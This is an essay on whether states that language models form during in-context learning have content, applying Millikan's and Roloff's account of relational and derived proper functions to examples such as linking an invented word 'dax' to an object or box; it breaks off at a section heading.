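# Derived and relational proper functions for representations formed during in-context learning

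## Why representations formed within a prompt raise a problem

Large language models can use a new word that is defined in a single message. Suppose a user types: "A dax is a brass key and a fep is a glass bead. Mira put the dax in a drawer and the fep in a jar. What is in the drawer?" A current model answers that it is a brass key. Nothing in the model's training tied "dax" to keys, so it must have formed some internal state connecting the two while processing the message. That state is gone once the user deletes the conversation.

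Is the state about the key? Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. Teleosemantics, a well-developed family of theories, explains content in terms of functions, and functions in terms of a history of selection. A state that formed a second ago, for a word nobody had used in that sense before, seems to have no such history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who did much to build teleosemantics, also proposed that a new thing can take its function from the mechanism that made it. She called such functions relational and derived. She made the proposal in 1984 for animals, languages and tools, and it is an open question whether it also applies to the link between "dax" and the key.

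The question is also narrower than whether a language model has a mind, understands language or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some states of language models have content, but they add that this does not give a system any of these. Showing that a system has them would need further argument.

### What happens when a model processes a prompt

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Invented names often break into several tokens. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave vision-language models made-up names for unfamiliar objects, then showed them altered versions of those objects. The study kept only names that were exactly three tokens long.

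The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its weights are stored settings that determine what each layer does to its input, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input. Everything the model picks up about "dax" from Mira's story is in its activations. An in-context state is a pattern of activations that a model forms while processing one prompt and that disappears with the context.

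Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the stream after a layer as a sum. In slightly simplified notation:

h(n) = h(n−1) + Attention(h(n−1)) + MLP(h′(n))

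Here h(n) is the stream after layer n, and h′(n) is the stream after attention has added to it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and copies over a mixture of their information, weighted by the scores. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the word "bank", which heads can push toward the sense of "riverbank" when "water" and "mud" are nearby. In the dax prompt, information about the key can get from the first sentence to the end of the question only through attention heads.

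The weights come from training. The model predicts the next token of a text, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and gradient descent slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After very many such steps, the developers freeze the weights and release the model.

In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Interest in it grew rapidly after Brown and colleagues described it in large language models in 2020. Whether a transformer develops this ability depends partly on its training data. Chan and colleagues, whose experiments Barez and colleagues summarise, trained transformers on artificial sequences and found in-context learning only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. On uniform data, the networks stored what they learned in their weights instead. According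 to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), researchers have extracted a state from a prompt containing worked examples, inserted it into a run without examples, and got the model to perform the task.

### Reading activations and replacing them

Researchers often train a probe to find out what information an activation carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains the method with an imaginary English-French translation model. Researchers record the activations of the model's first hidden layer on many inputs, then train a small separate network to predict from those activations alone whether the input was English or French. If the probe's error settles at a low value, the layer contains information about the input's language. On the dax prompt, a probe would use the activations at "dax" to predict which object the story had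 assigned to that name.

A successful probe leaves open whether the model itself does anything with the information, a limitation that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Activation patching tests for use. Take a second prompt with the names swapped, so that a dax is a glass bead. Run the model on it and save the activation at some layer and position. Then run the original prompt again, but overwrite the matching activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from key to bead, that activation made a difference to the output. A common score for the size of the effect is

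recovery = (M(patched) − M(original)) / (M(second) − M(original))

where M measures how strongly the output favours the second prompt's answer. A value near 1 means that the patched activation accounts for most of the difference between the two runs, and a value near 0 means that it accounts for almost none. The score can stray outside that range, and it behaves badly when the two prompts yield nearly the same output. Patching also works in the other direction: in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the researchers corrupt a prompt, restore one activation from the clean run, and measure how far the prediction moves back toward the right answer.

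Probing and patching can disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count off those tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. Because this result comes from vision models, it does not carry over directly to the dax prompt, but it is reason enough to want both kinds of evidence.

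### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose both methods succeed, so that a probe reads "key" off the activation and patching it changes the answer. This doesn't show that the state is about the key, because the same activation also correlates with the presence of the words "brass key" in the prompt, with whichever item the user mentioned first, and with a high probability for a certain answer. Further experiments can distinguish some of these, for instance by changing the order of the items. They improve the list of correlations and effects, but the list doesn't determine which entry is the content.

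Mistakes make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with a theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat, the theory implies that her state represents "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. Every apparent error becomes part of the content in this way, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the problem to the claim that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. It also cites a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that makes the problem more pressing, namely that the number of spurious correlations between activations and a given property grows as models do.

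A theory of content therefore has to allow for misrepresentation. Suppose the model answers "a glass bead". Its internal state may have wrongly assigned the name "dax" to the bead, or the state may have been right and a later step garbled it. We can only tell these faults apart if we have a standard for what the state was supposed to correspond to.

Teleosemantics takes that standard from functions. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. On Millikan's version, a representation stands between a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Its content is, roughly, the condition that must hold in the world for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why such consumers were selected. When a frog's visual system produces a certain signal, the frog's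 tongue shoots out. This response fed ancestral frogs when the signal coincided with food, so on Millikan's account the signal means that frog food is present. Karen Neander held that it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system evolved to respond to. Both accounts derive the content from past selection.

The basic notion is the direct proper function, an effect for which selection favoured a thing's ancestors and which therefore helps explain why the thing exists. The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping kept earlier animals alive to pass on the genes for hearts, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives more exact conditions: the item must be a reproduction of earlier items, those items must have had the effect partly because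 of the properties it copies from them, and the item must exist because they had that effect. A diseased heart that cannot pump meets these conditions, so it still has the function of pumping. In *Biofunctions* (2021), she adds that the trait must have won out over actual competitors because of the effect. She also explains that "normative" here means only that there is a measure from which real items can depart, and implies no praise or blame.

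Millikan openly accepts that, on this definition, if molecules came together by pure accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, however well it pumped. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is the best-known version of the case, and on standard teleosemantic theories Swampman has no thoughts about anything when he first appears. This follows directly from letting history fix functions, though many people find it very hard to accept. Letting history fix functions also creates a problem in the dax case.

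### The argument from missing history

Language models did not evolve, but they do have a past. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection: weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to stay, much as traits that raise fitness do. They also note a difference, since mutation is random while gradient descent moves the weights deliberately toward lower loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière require two things of a state with content, that it carry information about something and that selection have favoured it for carrying that information, and they argue that training can supply the second. Grant that for the moment. The difficulty is that training ended before the user typed anything:

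1. A state has content only if it has a function.
2. A state has a function only if states of its type have a history of selection.
3. An in-context state has no such history.
4. So an in-context state has no content.

Teleosemantics has faced nearly the same argument about people. Garson and Papineau observe in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that people think about microwave ovens and traffic lights, though natural selection had no chance to favour states for tracking either. The general objection, which Roloff discusses in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, is that a trait that arises during an individual's life has no evolutionary history of its own. One popular reply is that learning is a kind of selection, because trial and error preserves some neural connections and eliminates others. That reply is harder to use for in-context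 learning, because a prompt doesn't change any of the model's weights.

How much the argument covers depends on what counts as a state's type. In philosophy, a token is a particular instance of a type, not a piece of text. A newborn's heart is a new token of an old type, and it has its function from the start. Many of the states a model enters during a prompt are also new tokens of existing types. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When they forced it to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the weights encode such a feature, which then appears in activations. Each activation of the feature is a new token of a type that training shaped, so the missing-history argument does not apply to it.

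Some apparent in-context learning may belong here too. Min and colleagues found that models can "learn" common tasks from examples with randomised labels, which suggests that the examples activate a task already stored in the weights. Invented words aren't always new to a model either. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), a baseline model sometimes defined "wug" as "a type of bird", presumably because a famous 1958 psychology test used the word for a birdlike creature.

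At the other extreme, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of tokens that followed a random walk on a grid. As the sequence grew longer, the model's internal vectors for those tokens rearranged themselves, quite suddenly, to mirror the grid. It is hard to see how training could have selected that arrangement, since the experimenters specified the grid only in the prompt. This makes the arrangement as strong a candidate as any for a state of a new type.

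The dax example falls somewhere between. The state is probably of an old type if it is described coarsely, as a link between some name and some object, since ordinary text is full of names that a reader has to attach to things. (Researchers call such links bindings, and have run experiments on how models store them.) But it has no predecessors when described finely, as a link between "dax" and a brass key. The coarse description gives the state a history, but anyone who relies on it still has to explain how such a general history can fix a particular content, making this state about the key and its neighbour about the bead.

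Millikan's account of how new things get functions offers such an explanation. On this account, the second premise is false as stated, because a state needs no selection history of its own if the mechanism that produced it has one. Other theorists still require a history but deny the third premise, arguing that something like selection can take place within a single prompt, where some states persist because of their effects. A more radical response is to drop the history requirement and derive functions from the purposes of the people who use the model, or from what a state now contributes to the system around it. One could also reject the first premise and explain content by information or structural resemblance alone, though Garson and Papineau argue that such theories have struggled to account for error. Finally, one can accept the conclusion and hold that the state that gets the model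 from "dax" to "brass key" is a useful mechanism but is not about anything.

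## How Millikan assigns functions to things that are new

Millikan set out her account of functions in the first two chapters of *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Chapter 1 covers things that have functions because of what their own ancestors did. In Chapter 2, she turns to things that seem to have no ancestors and argues that many of them are less new than they look.

### Families and relational functions

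Millikan defines a reproductively established family as a group of items that resemble one another because they descend by copying from common models. Genes form such families directly, but hearts don't, because genes build each heart afresh rather than copying it from another heart. Millikan therefore adds higher-order families, whose members come from producers that have the function of making things of that sort. An item has a direct proper function only if it belongs to a family of either kind and selection favoured its ancestors for some effect. Words and customs can form families too, since the copying need not be genetic. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, Millikan (2014) recalls that her earlier phrase "biological functions" misled readers into thinking that every proper function comes from the selection of genes.

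The heart has to produce the same effect every time. Other things have relational functions, which means they have to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else. What they must produce therefore varies with the circumstances. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan gives the example of an adding machine that returns 237 one day and 257,000 another. On both days it does the same thing, which is to return the sum of the numbers put in. She holds that we should describe a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing performs it, and she calls this the descriptive generality requirement. For example, if generations of heat stress give fruit flies thick skins, the function of the skins is insulation and not just protection from heat, because the same physical principle would protect the flies from cold.

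A footnote in the same paper adds an exception. If the machine works by consulting a huge chart that already lists all the sums, no general principle explains how it gets each one right, and Millikan says that no relational description of how it adds would be correct. So whether a mechanism has a relational function can depend on how it works inside, even if its outputs match those of a machine that calculates the sums.

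### The chameleon

Chameleons have a mechanism that rearranges the pigment in their skin. Roloff notes that it may have evolved partly or wholly for social signalling, but if we assume that it evolved for camouflage, its function is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. If b is the background and R is the relation of matching, the mechanism's function is to produce a skin colour p such that R(p, b).

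When the chameleon sits on a brown log, the log's colour is the adaptor, the item to which the product has to be related on this occasion. Given that adaptor, the mechanism has the adapted proper function of turning the skin brown. It loses this function when the chameleon walks onto a leaf. The resulting brown colouring is an adapted device. Because the mechanism matches colours to hide the animal from predators, the colouring has the derived proper function of hiding it. The mechanism and the colouring have these functions even if no chameleon has ever been quite that shade before.

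Millikan describes derived functions as "just fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts". She points out that being brown has no place in the general explanation of how chameleons hide, since any other colour would have worked equally well against a background of that colour. Strictly, she says, only the whole arrangement of matching skin and background has the function. The word "adapted" here means only that the function is fitted to a present circumstance, and has nothing to do with evolutionary adaptation.

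### The waggle dance

The chameleon's colour works by not being noticed. A honeybee's waggle dance has an audience, which makes it a better model for representation. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the bees that watch it fly off to the nectar. Suppose the nectar lies 40° to the right of the sun. On a vertical comb the dancer runs at 40° to the right of straight up, and the others leave the hive at 40° to the right of the sun. Let g be the rule that takes the nectar's direction φ to a dance angle, and h the rule that takes a dance angle to a direction of flight. The system works when

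h(g(φ)) = φ

whatever φ happens to be. Selection favoured mechanisms that follow g and h. It did not have to favour anything specific to 40°.

A bee may dance at an angle that no bee in its lineage has ever used, because nectar never lay in exactly that direction. Millikan argues that the dance still has a function because, although it has no ancestors of its own exact form, it has many under a more general description. It is a waggle dance, and waggle dances have always had the function of sending bees in a direction that depends on the dance's form.

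Roloff works through a case in which the nectar lies to the southeast. The table follows that analysis.

| Stage | The dance-making mechanism in general | The same mechanism when nectar lies southeast | The dance it then makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancing | Make a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location (direct, relational) | Make this particular dance (adapted) | None, since this stage consists in making the dance |
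| Flight | Make the other bees fly toward the nectar (direct, relational) | Make them fly southeast (adapted) | Make them fly southeast (derived, adapted) |
| Food | Bring in nectar (direct, not relational) | No separate adapted function | Bring in nectar (derived, not adapted) |

The dance inherits whatever its maker still has to achieve once the dance exists.

### Roloff's definition

Roloff states the general pattern in symbols. Let m be a producer, m\* its product, and F₁ and F₂ two effects. Then m\* has F₂ as a derived proper function if and only if:

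1. m has both F₁ and F₂ as proper functions;
2. m performs F₂ by first performing F₁;
3. m produced m\* in a way that approximates, to some undefined degree, a Normal explanation of how m performs F₁.

In practice F₁ is the making of the product, such as the dance, and F₂ is something further, such as the flight.

Condition 1 excludes accidental effects. A dance may attract a beekeeper's attention, but the mechanism does not have the function of attracting beekeepers, so the dance doesn't have that function either.

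Condition 2 limits the inheritance to functions that form a series, in which the producer achieves the later effect by way of the earlier one. Many functions don't form a series. A waterfowl's feathers keep the bird warm, and they also trap air that keeps it afloat. Roloff calls such functions alternative, because the feathers can perform either one without the other. Blood has simultaneous functions, because it has to carry oxygen, nutrients and hormones all at once. A product inherits neither kind. For example, a gland might make a pigment for camouflage and also make a hormone that regulates digestion. The pigment plays no part in regulating digestion, but if products inherited all their producers' functions, it would have that function and be failing at it.

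"Normal explanation" in condition 3 is Millikan's technical term, marked by the capital N, for an explanation of how a function was performed on the past occasions that account for its selection. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* (2006), gives the example of the heart. The explanation mentions the heart's structure, the blood vessels connected to it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it. A less proximate explanation might add where the impulses come from. Normal conditions are the circumstances that the most proximate explanation has to mention, and they need not be common. For example, most sperm never fertilise an egg, though that is their function. With an adapted device, the explanation is general. The way the pigment mechanism matches skin to any background explains the brown skin.

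### Malformed products and false beliefs

Condition 3 requires only an approximation because Millikan wants faulty products to count. Just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, a chameleon's colouring that fails to match the log still has the function of hiding the animal, provided that the mechanism made it in roughly the usual way. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* explains that producers sometimes work in conditions that are not normal for them, so their products may be unable to perform their functions. Roloff applies this to belief, arguing that if a belief had to come about in a completely Normal way, every belief would be true.

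This flexibility makes the theory less precise. The definition does not fix the point at which a badly executed dance becomes mere twitching. Millikan regards this sort of vagueness as harmless, since she thinks the divisions in nature are seldom sharp. But people can then disagree about hard cases that the definition does not settle, as happens below with drugs.

Suppose the nectar is at 40° and a tired bee dances at 60°. The dance has the function of sending the other bees off at 40° because of the mechanism that produced it and the nectar's actual location. It also has the function of sending them off at 60° because it is a waggle dance with this particular form. This looks like one of the conflicts between functions that Roloff says Millikan's apparatus allows. The dance's content has to be that the nectar is at 60°. Otherwise each dance would be about the nectar's true location whatever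 its angle, and no dance could be wrong. So a function derived from the producer and the adaptor isn't enough to determine what a dance or a belief is about.

### From function to content

Kingsbury finds the same limit in Millikan's account of belief. On this reading, the mechanisms that form beliefs are like the chameleon's pigment mechanism. Their function is to produce beliefs that stand in the right relation to the world, and each belief inherits the function of taking part in inferences that help to satisfy desires and form further beliefs. Even if someone is the first person ever to believe that there is play-dough stuck to their computer mouse, the belief has this function. But Kingsbury says that this "gets us only part of the way", because it doesn't explain why that belief, and not some other, is the right one to form when there is play-dough on the mouse.

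The rest of the answer is a mapping rule, which pairs a range of representations with a range of situations, as g pairs dance angles with directions. Any two large sets can be paired in countless ways, and for Millikan the relevant rule is the one that explains how the consumers of the representations succeeded in the past. Because the rule is systematic, it covers cases that have never come up. The play-dough belief's relations to other beliefs about play-dough, about mice and about things being stuck to things determine which situation it corresponds to.

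The rule also picks out one Normal condition from many. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their introduction to the collection *Millikan and Her Critics*, give the example of beavers, which slap their tails on the water when there is danger. Beavers that hear the slap can flee only if they have enough oxygen, so oxygen is also a Normal condition. But the time and place of the slap vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything about oxygen, so the slap means danger. Ryder and colleagues also report Nicholas Shea's argument that a one-to-one correspondence is too undemanding a relation for the role the theory gives the mapping. Shea offers this as a friendly amendment and proposes a replacement.

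On this account a false belief can be useful. Kingsbury imagines taking an umbrella because of a mistaken belief that it will rain, and staying dry when a water pipe bursts. The belief helped satisfy a desire, but by luck, in a way that isn't part of a Normal explanation. A harder case is the belief, supposedly common among mothers, that childbirth hurt less than it did. Selection may have favoured it because it encourages women to have more children. Kingsbury answers that the belief gets its content from the wider system it belongs to, in which beliefs generally help by being true. Only a mechanism that produced beliefs because they were false, and that didn't depend on mechanisms that produce true ones, could threaten Millikan's theory.

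### Democracy and microwave ovens

Philosophers have long raised the argument from missing history about human thoughts, with "democracy" as a standard example. Christopher Peacocke gave a version of it in 1992, and Justin Garson pressed it again in a 2019 book, arguing that nothing in us evolved to respond to microwave ovens or celebrities.

Roloff answers that this overlooks relational functions. Suppose we evolved a mechanism that forms a concept of whatever kind of thing we have just met, and the concept's purpose is to collect and store information about that kind. Almost anything can then be the adaptor. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism has the adapted function of forming a concept of democracy, and the concept has the derived function of gathering information about democracies. Millikan describes a simpler case in sea otters. A young otter learns to eat whatever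 its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup's learned state has the derived function of getting it to collect and eat urchins, while another mother's pup may end up with a state for abalone. Such functions can also be nested to any depth. A mechanism for forming concepts produces concepts with functions of their own, and these help to produce beliefs.

This reply shows that novelty alone is not an obstacle. It does not show that people have a mechanism with such an open function, and Roloff claims only that they plausibly do. The reply also works only if there is a fact about what the adaptor is. A child who first hears of democracy in a lesson about Athens encounters a word, a system of voting and an ancient city at the same time. "Whatever was just experienced" covers all three, but the mechanism's relational function has to select one.

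Millikan's later work addresses part of this problem. As Garson and Papineau describe it, a person keeps a way of recognising a kind only if it doesn't lead to contradictions. Someone who can't tell cotton candy from fibreglass insulation will taste the stuff and judge it sweet on one occasion but not on another, and will then have to drop or refine the category. This test can expose a concept that treats two kinds as one. It is less obvious that the test could separate democracy from voting, since a learner could have consistent beliefs about either.

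### Whether derived functions are an extra theory

Garson accepts that direct and derived functions together can assign functions to new things, but objects to how they do it. The traditional theory first denies direct functions to anything that hasn't been reproduced, then gives such things functions "of a lesser rank", which looks ad hoc to Garson. Garson also thinks the method covers only a limited range of new things, because it has the same limits as compositionality, the building of new messages from a fixed stock of parts. A bee can indicate many different locations by varying the angle, speed, time and place of its dance, but no combination of these will produce a dance about communism.

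The point about bees is true, since their dances evolved only to give the location of nectar, but Roloff replies that other mechanisms may have far more open-ended functions. Garson himself accepts one such mechanism, since he and Papineau allow that classical conditioning has the function of forming associations that represent whatever regularities the animal's present environment contains. They say that when a dog learns that a bell comes before food, the new connection has a derived function. The adaptor here is the pairing of bells and food, but it could have been any of indefinitely many other pairs.

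Roloff and Millikan both answer the charge that the theory is ad hoc by saying that it contains no extra part. If selection favoured the chameleon's mechanism for matching colours, the mechanism has a relational function, whatever we call it. Saying that it now has the function of turning the skin brown means only that it has the matching function and that the chameleon is on something brown. Millikan writes that her terminology "adds nothing to the original definition". Roloff adds that Garson's own theory would need the same terms, since some functions on that theory will be relational too.

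Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations* (2024), concentrates on the step from the mechanism's function to the product's. Someone could accept that structures in the chameleon's brain have the function of hiding it, and that they have normally done so by producing patterns that match the background, and still deny without contradiction that the present pattern has a function. Capraru concludes that derived functions need a separate clause, so that "proper function" covers two different things. Capraru also considers assigning the function to the whole match between skin and background instead, but rejects this using the example of a pen, which matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory and may be used decades later on another continent.

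Roloff replies that not all functions have to be relational. A pen, like a heart, is supposed to produce the same effect every time, whereas what a camera is supposed to produce depends on the scene in front of it. Functions of every kind depend on a history of selection, which for an adapted device is the history of the mechanism that made it.

This answers the pen example but not the logical point. The definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* has two alternative conditions, one for reproductions and one for products, and the first doesn't imply the second. That would be a serious fault in an analysis of what the word "function" means, but Millikan is offering a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which she thinks is justified by its usefulness. Anyone who still objects to giving functions to products can restate each claim about a derived function as a claim about what the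 producer has the function of achieving through its product. The restated claim still allows for error, since the producer can make a product that doesn't achieve that result.

### Persistence functions

Garson would rather widen the core theory than rely on derivation. On his generalised selected effects theory, a trait can get a function from an activity that led it either to reproduce more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them. A thing acquires a persistence function when it has lasted because of some effect, without having been reproduced.

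Garson and Papineau illustrate this with a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat tries both kinds of object. Only the red ones bring a reward, so the synapse from the "red" neuron survives and the other is eliminated. The surviving synapse is still there because it caused feeding, even though it hasn't copied itself, and Garson and Papineau conclude that causing feeding is now its function. They use this function to derive what the synapse's activity represents. It represents something edible on Millikan's approach, which bases content on the representation's consumer, and something red on Neander's.

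Garson restates the main argument for the theory in *Functions and Populations* (2024). Philosophers explain functions by selection because this shows how a trait's effect can help explain why the trait exists, and how a trait can have a function it fails to perform. Retention accounts for both just as well, so it would be arbitrary to require copying.

The usual objection is that retention is too common to confer functions. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks that their hardness has a function. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because how fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others, whereas synapses compete. They also point out that neural selection can be cumulative, with the winners of one round competing in the next. But they hesitate to require this, because the dark wings of the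 peppered moth spread through one simple change, and most people would still say that the wings have the function of camouflage.

Roloff allows that one thing might have both a persistence function and a derived function, but thinks it would be hard to show that neural selection acts within a definite population. A thing gets a persistence function only after it has itself been through selection, while an adapted device has its derived functions as soon as its producer has made it.

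### Conditioning and addictive drugs

The two theories tend to agree about ordinary learning. Garson and Papineau concede that natural selection produced all the familiar mechanisms of selection within a lifetime, so whatever those mechanisms produce will have derived functions too. Garson and Papineau therefore use addiction to distinguish the theories.

In operant conditioning, an animal repeats behaviour that has had good results. When a reward is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the synapses involved in getting it. Alcohol, nicotine and cocaine cause dopamine release whether or not anything rewarding has happened, so they strengthen the behaviour that led to taking them. Garson and Papineau find it natural to say that this behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug. They deny that such a function could derive from the conditioning system, which evolved to promote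 behaviour with biologically rewarding outcomes. In their view, a "rogue" selection process, an unintended by-product of the normal one, has created the function by itself.

Roloff appeals to condition 3. The dopamine strengthens the synapses in the usual way, and only its source is unusual. The conditioning system isn't broken, just as a coffee machine without coffee isn't broken. The synapses have therefore come about in a way that approximates a Normal explanation, and have derived functions.

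If the approximation is close enough, this shows that the synapses have some derived function, but it is less clear that they have the one Garson and Papineau had in mind. By Roloff's definition, a product inherits the function of achieving what its producer achieves by means of it, and the conditioning system strengthens synapses to produce behaviour that brings biological rewards. On that reading, a drinker's synapses resemble a false belief, because they fail to perform their function. Garson and Papineau instead take the synapses' function to be getting the drinker to alcohol, which they do very well. Roloff does say that the synapses are adapted partly to the drug-taking, so perhaps they also have the narrower function of producing more of it, but only as a means to a reward that doesn't come. The two theories can therefore still disagree about whether the same synapse is performing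 its function, even though the example doesn't reveal a gap in Millikan's theory.

### Producers that have no function

A derived function has to come from something that already has a function. On Millikan's theory, the first appearance of a trait has no function if no functional mechanism produced it. Roloff points out that the trait's products have no functions either, because only something with a relational function can produce an adapted device with an adapted function. If a chameleon came into being by accident, as Swampman does, its skin would still match its surroundings, but none of the colours would have the function of hiding it. Persistence functions relax the requirement for a history without removing it, because a thing can acquire a persistence function without being copied but must still have lasted through a process of selection.

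The producer must have a history, though not necessarily one of natural selection. A state that a language model forms while reading a prompt can therefore inherit a function only if training gave a function to the mechanism that formed it.

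## The view that these states inherit functions from trained mechanisms

Whether training gives functions to the mechanisms inside a language model is disputed. If it does, an in-context state could inherit functions from the mechanism that formed it, as a bee's dance inherits functions from the mechanism that makes dances.

This argument extends Millikan's and Roloff's work to the activations of a transformer. Millikan developed the notions it uses and the rule for getting from functions to content, and Roloff stated the three conditions for a derived function. Neither of them makes the argument, and either might reject the result.

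### The dax in box B

Given the prompt "The dax is in box B. The wug is in box F. Where is the dax?", a current model will answer that the dax is in box B. Suppose it does so in two steps. While the model processes the first sentence, one group of attention heads, the linking mechanism, forms a state that links "dax" to "B". When the question comes, another group, the lookup mechanism, uses that state to raise the probability of "B" as the answer. This circuit is schematic, and the experiments on variable binding discussed below bear on how closely real models resemble it.

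In Millikan's terms, the linking mechanism is the producer and the lookup mechanism is the consumer. The producer's relational function is to form a state that corresponds to whatever pairing of a name and a place the text has just introduced. Here the adaptor is the pairing of the dax with box B. The structure is the same whether that pairing involves the words in the prompt or an actual box. Given this adaptor, the producer has the adapted function of forming the dax–B state, which is the adapted device. The table follows Roloff's analysis of the waggle dance.

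| Stage | The linking mechanism in general | The same mechanism when the dax is in box B | The state it then forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Form a state that corresponds to the pairing (direct, relational) | Form the dax–B state (adapted) | None, since this stage consists in forming the state |
| Lookup | Make the lookup mechanism raise the probability of the place paired with the name in the question (direct, relational) | Make it raise the probability of "B" when the question is about the dax (adapted) | Make it raise the probability of "B" when the question is about the dax (derived, adapted) |
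| Prediction | Reduce prediction error (direct, not relational) | No separate adapted function | Reduce prediction error (derived, not adapted) |

The last row fits less well than nectar does. During training, the text already contained a next token to compare the prediction with. When a user asks a question, no text follows it until the model answers, so there is no prediction error to reduce. But a thing can have a function it has no chance to perform. Millikan counts the presence of other worker bees as a historically normal condition for the dance, and a dance in an empty hive presumably still has the function of bringing in nectar.

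The bee's formula carries over with one addition, because the lookup mechanism responds to a question as well as to a state. Let g(n, x) be the state that the linking mechanism forms for name n and place x. Let h(s, n) be the place whose probability the lookup mechanism raises when the state is s and the question is about n. The system works when

h(g(n, x), n) = x

for any name and any place. Training favoured weights that follow g and h, and it did not have to favour anything specific to the dax.

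Millikan points out that when astronauts walk on the Moon, the semicircular canals of their inner ears still do what they evolved to do, which is help keep people upright in a gravitational field of any strength. In the same way, the linking mechanism does what it was trained to do when it links "dax", as it does with any other name.

### Checking the conditions

By Roloff's definition, the linking mechanism must first have two proper functions: forming the state and getting the right place looked up. Ordinary text gives some reason to think it could have acquired both. Stories, recipes and manuals introduce things, describe where they are and refer back to them later, so weights that tracked locations would have made the later words easier to predict. On the assumption already granted, this amounts to selection.

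The mechanism must also achieve the lookup by way of forming the state. Here, the mathematics of training gives better evidence than biologists usually have. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the loss. If a weight w in the linking mechanism affects the loss L only through the state s, the chain rule gives, in simplified form,

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂s) · (∂s/∂w)

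The factor ∂L/∂s measures how much the state affects the loss through everything the model computes afterwards. If no later mechanism had used such states, this factor would have been zero and prediction error would never have changed the weight. So training could favour forming links only because later mechanisms used them.

This requirement also limits what the state inherits. Suppose the same attention heads also help the model close quotation marks. They can do this without forming any link between a name and a place, so the dax–B state does not inherit that function.

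The requirement could also fail if the model doesn't use the earlier state. When the question arrives, the model might instead return to the first sentence and copy the letter that came after "dax is in box". Since the answer would be correct in either case, patching can help tell them apart. If overwriting the dax–B state changes the answer, the model was using that state.

Finally, the mechanism must have formed the state in a way that at least roughly fits the Normal explanation. That explanation would include a name, a place, a sentence relating them, and attention moving information from one position to the other. It would not include any particular name, just as the explanation of camouflage does not include brown in particular. With a clear prompt like this one, the process can fit the explanation exactly.

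If training confers functions and the schematic circuit is roughly right, then the dax–B state has the derived function of raising the probability of "B" when the question is about the dax.

### From function to truth condition

So far this describes only an effect that the state is supposed to have inside the model. Varying with the location of the dax can't be another of the state's functions because, as Kingsbury points out, functions are effects, and covarying with something is not an effect that a belief has. Roloff leaves open how whole representations get their content. The rest of the argument therefore depends on Millikan's rule about consumers.

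Vervet monkeys, for example, run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. According to *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in the collection *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, these responses determine what the calls represent. Each call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive.

The lookup mechanism responds to the dax–B state by raising the probability of "B" when the question is about the dax. In the past, such responses led to good predictions because the thing in question was in the place the mechanism favoured. For this response to succeed in the same way, the dax has to be in box B, which is the state's truth condition. More generally, a state s that links the name n to a place is true if and only if n is in h(s, n).

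Success also requires other conditions, such as electricity for the computer. But the state is not about electricity, because if the linking mechanism had formed a different state, success would have required a different location but the same electricity. A beaver's tail slap isn't about oxygen for the same reason.

This explains how a general history can fix a particular content. Training accounts for the rule, and the state's form determines which content the rule assigns to it. The dax–B state and the wug–F state have the same history when each is described as "a link between a name and a place", but the lookup mechanism responds to them differently, so they have different truth conditions.

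### When the model answers "box F"

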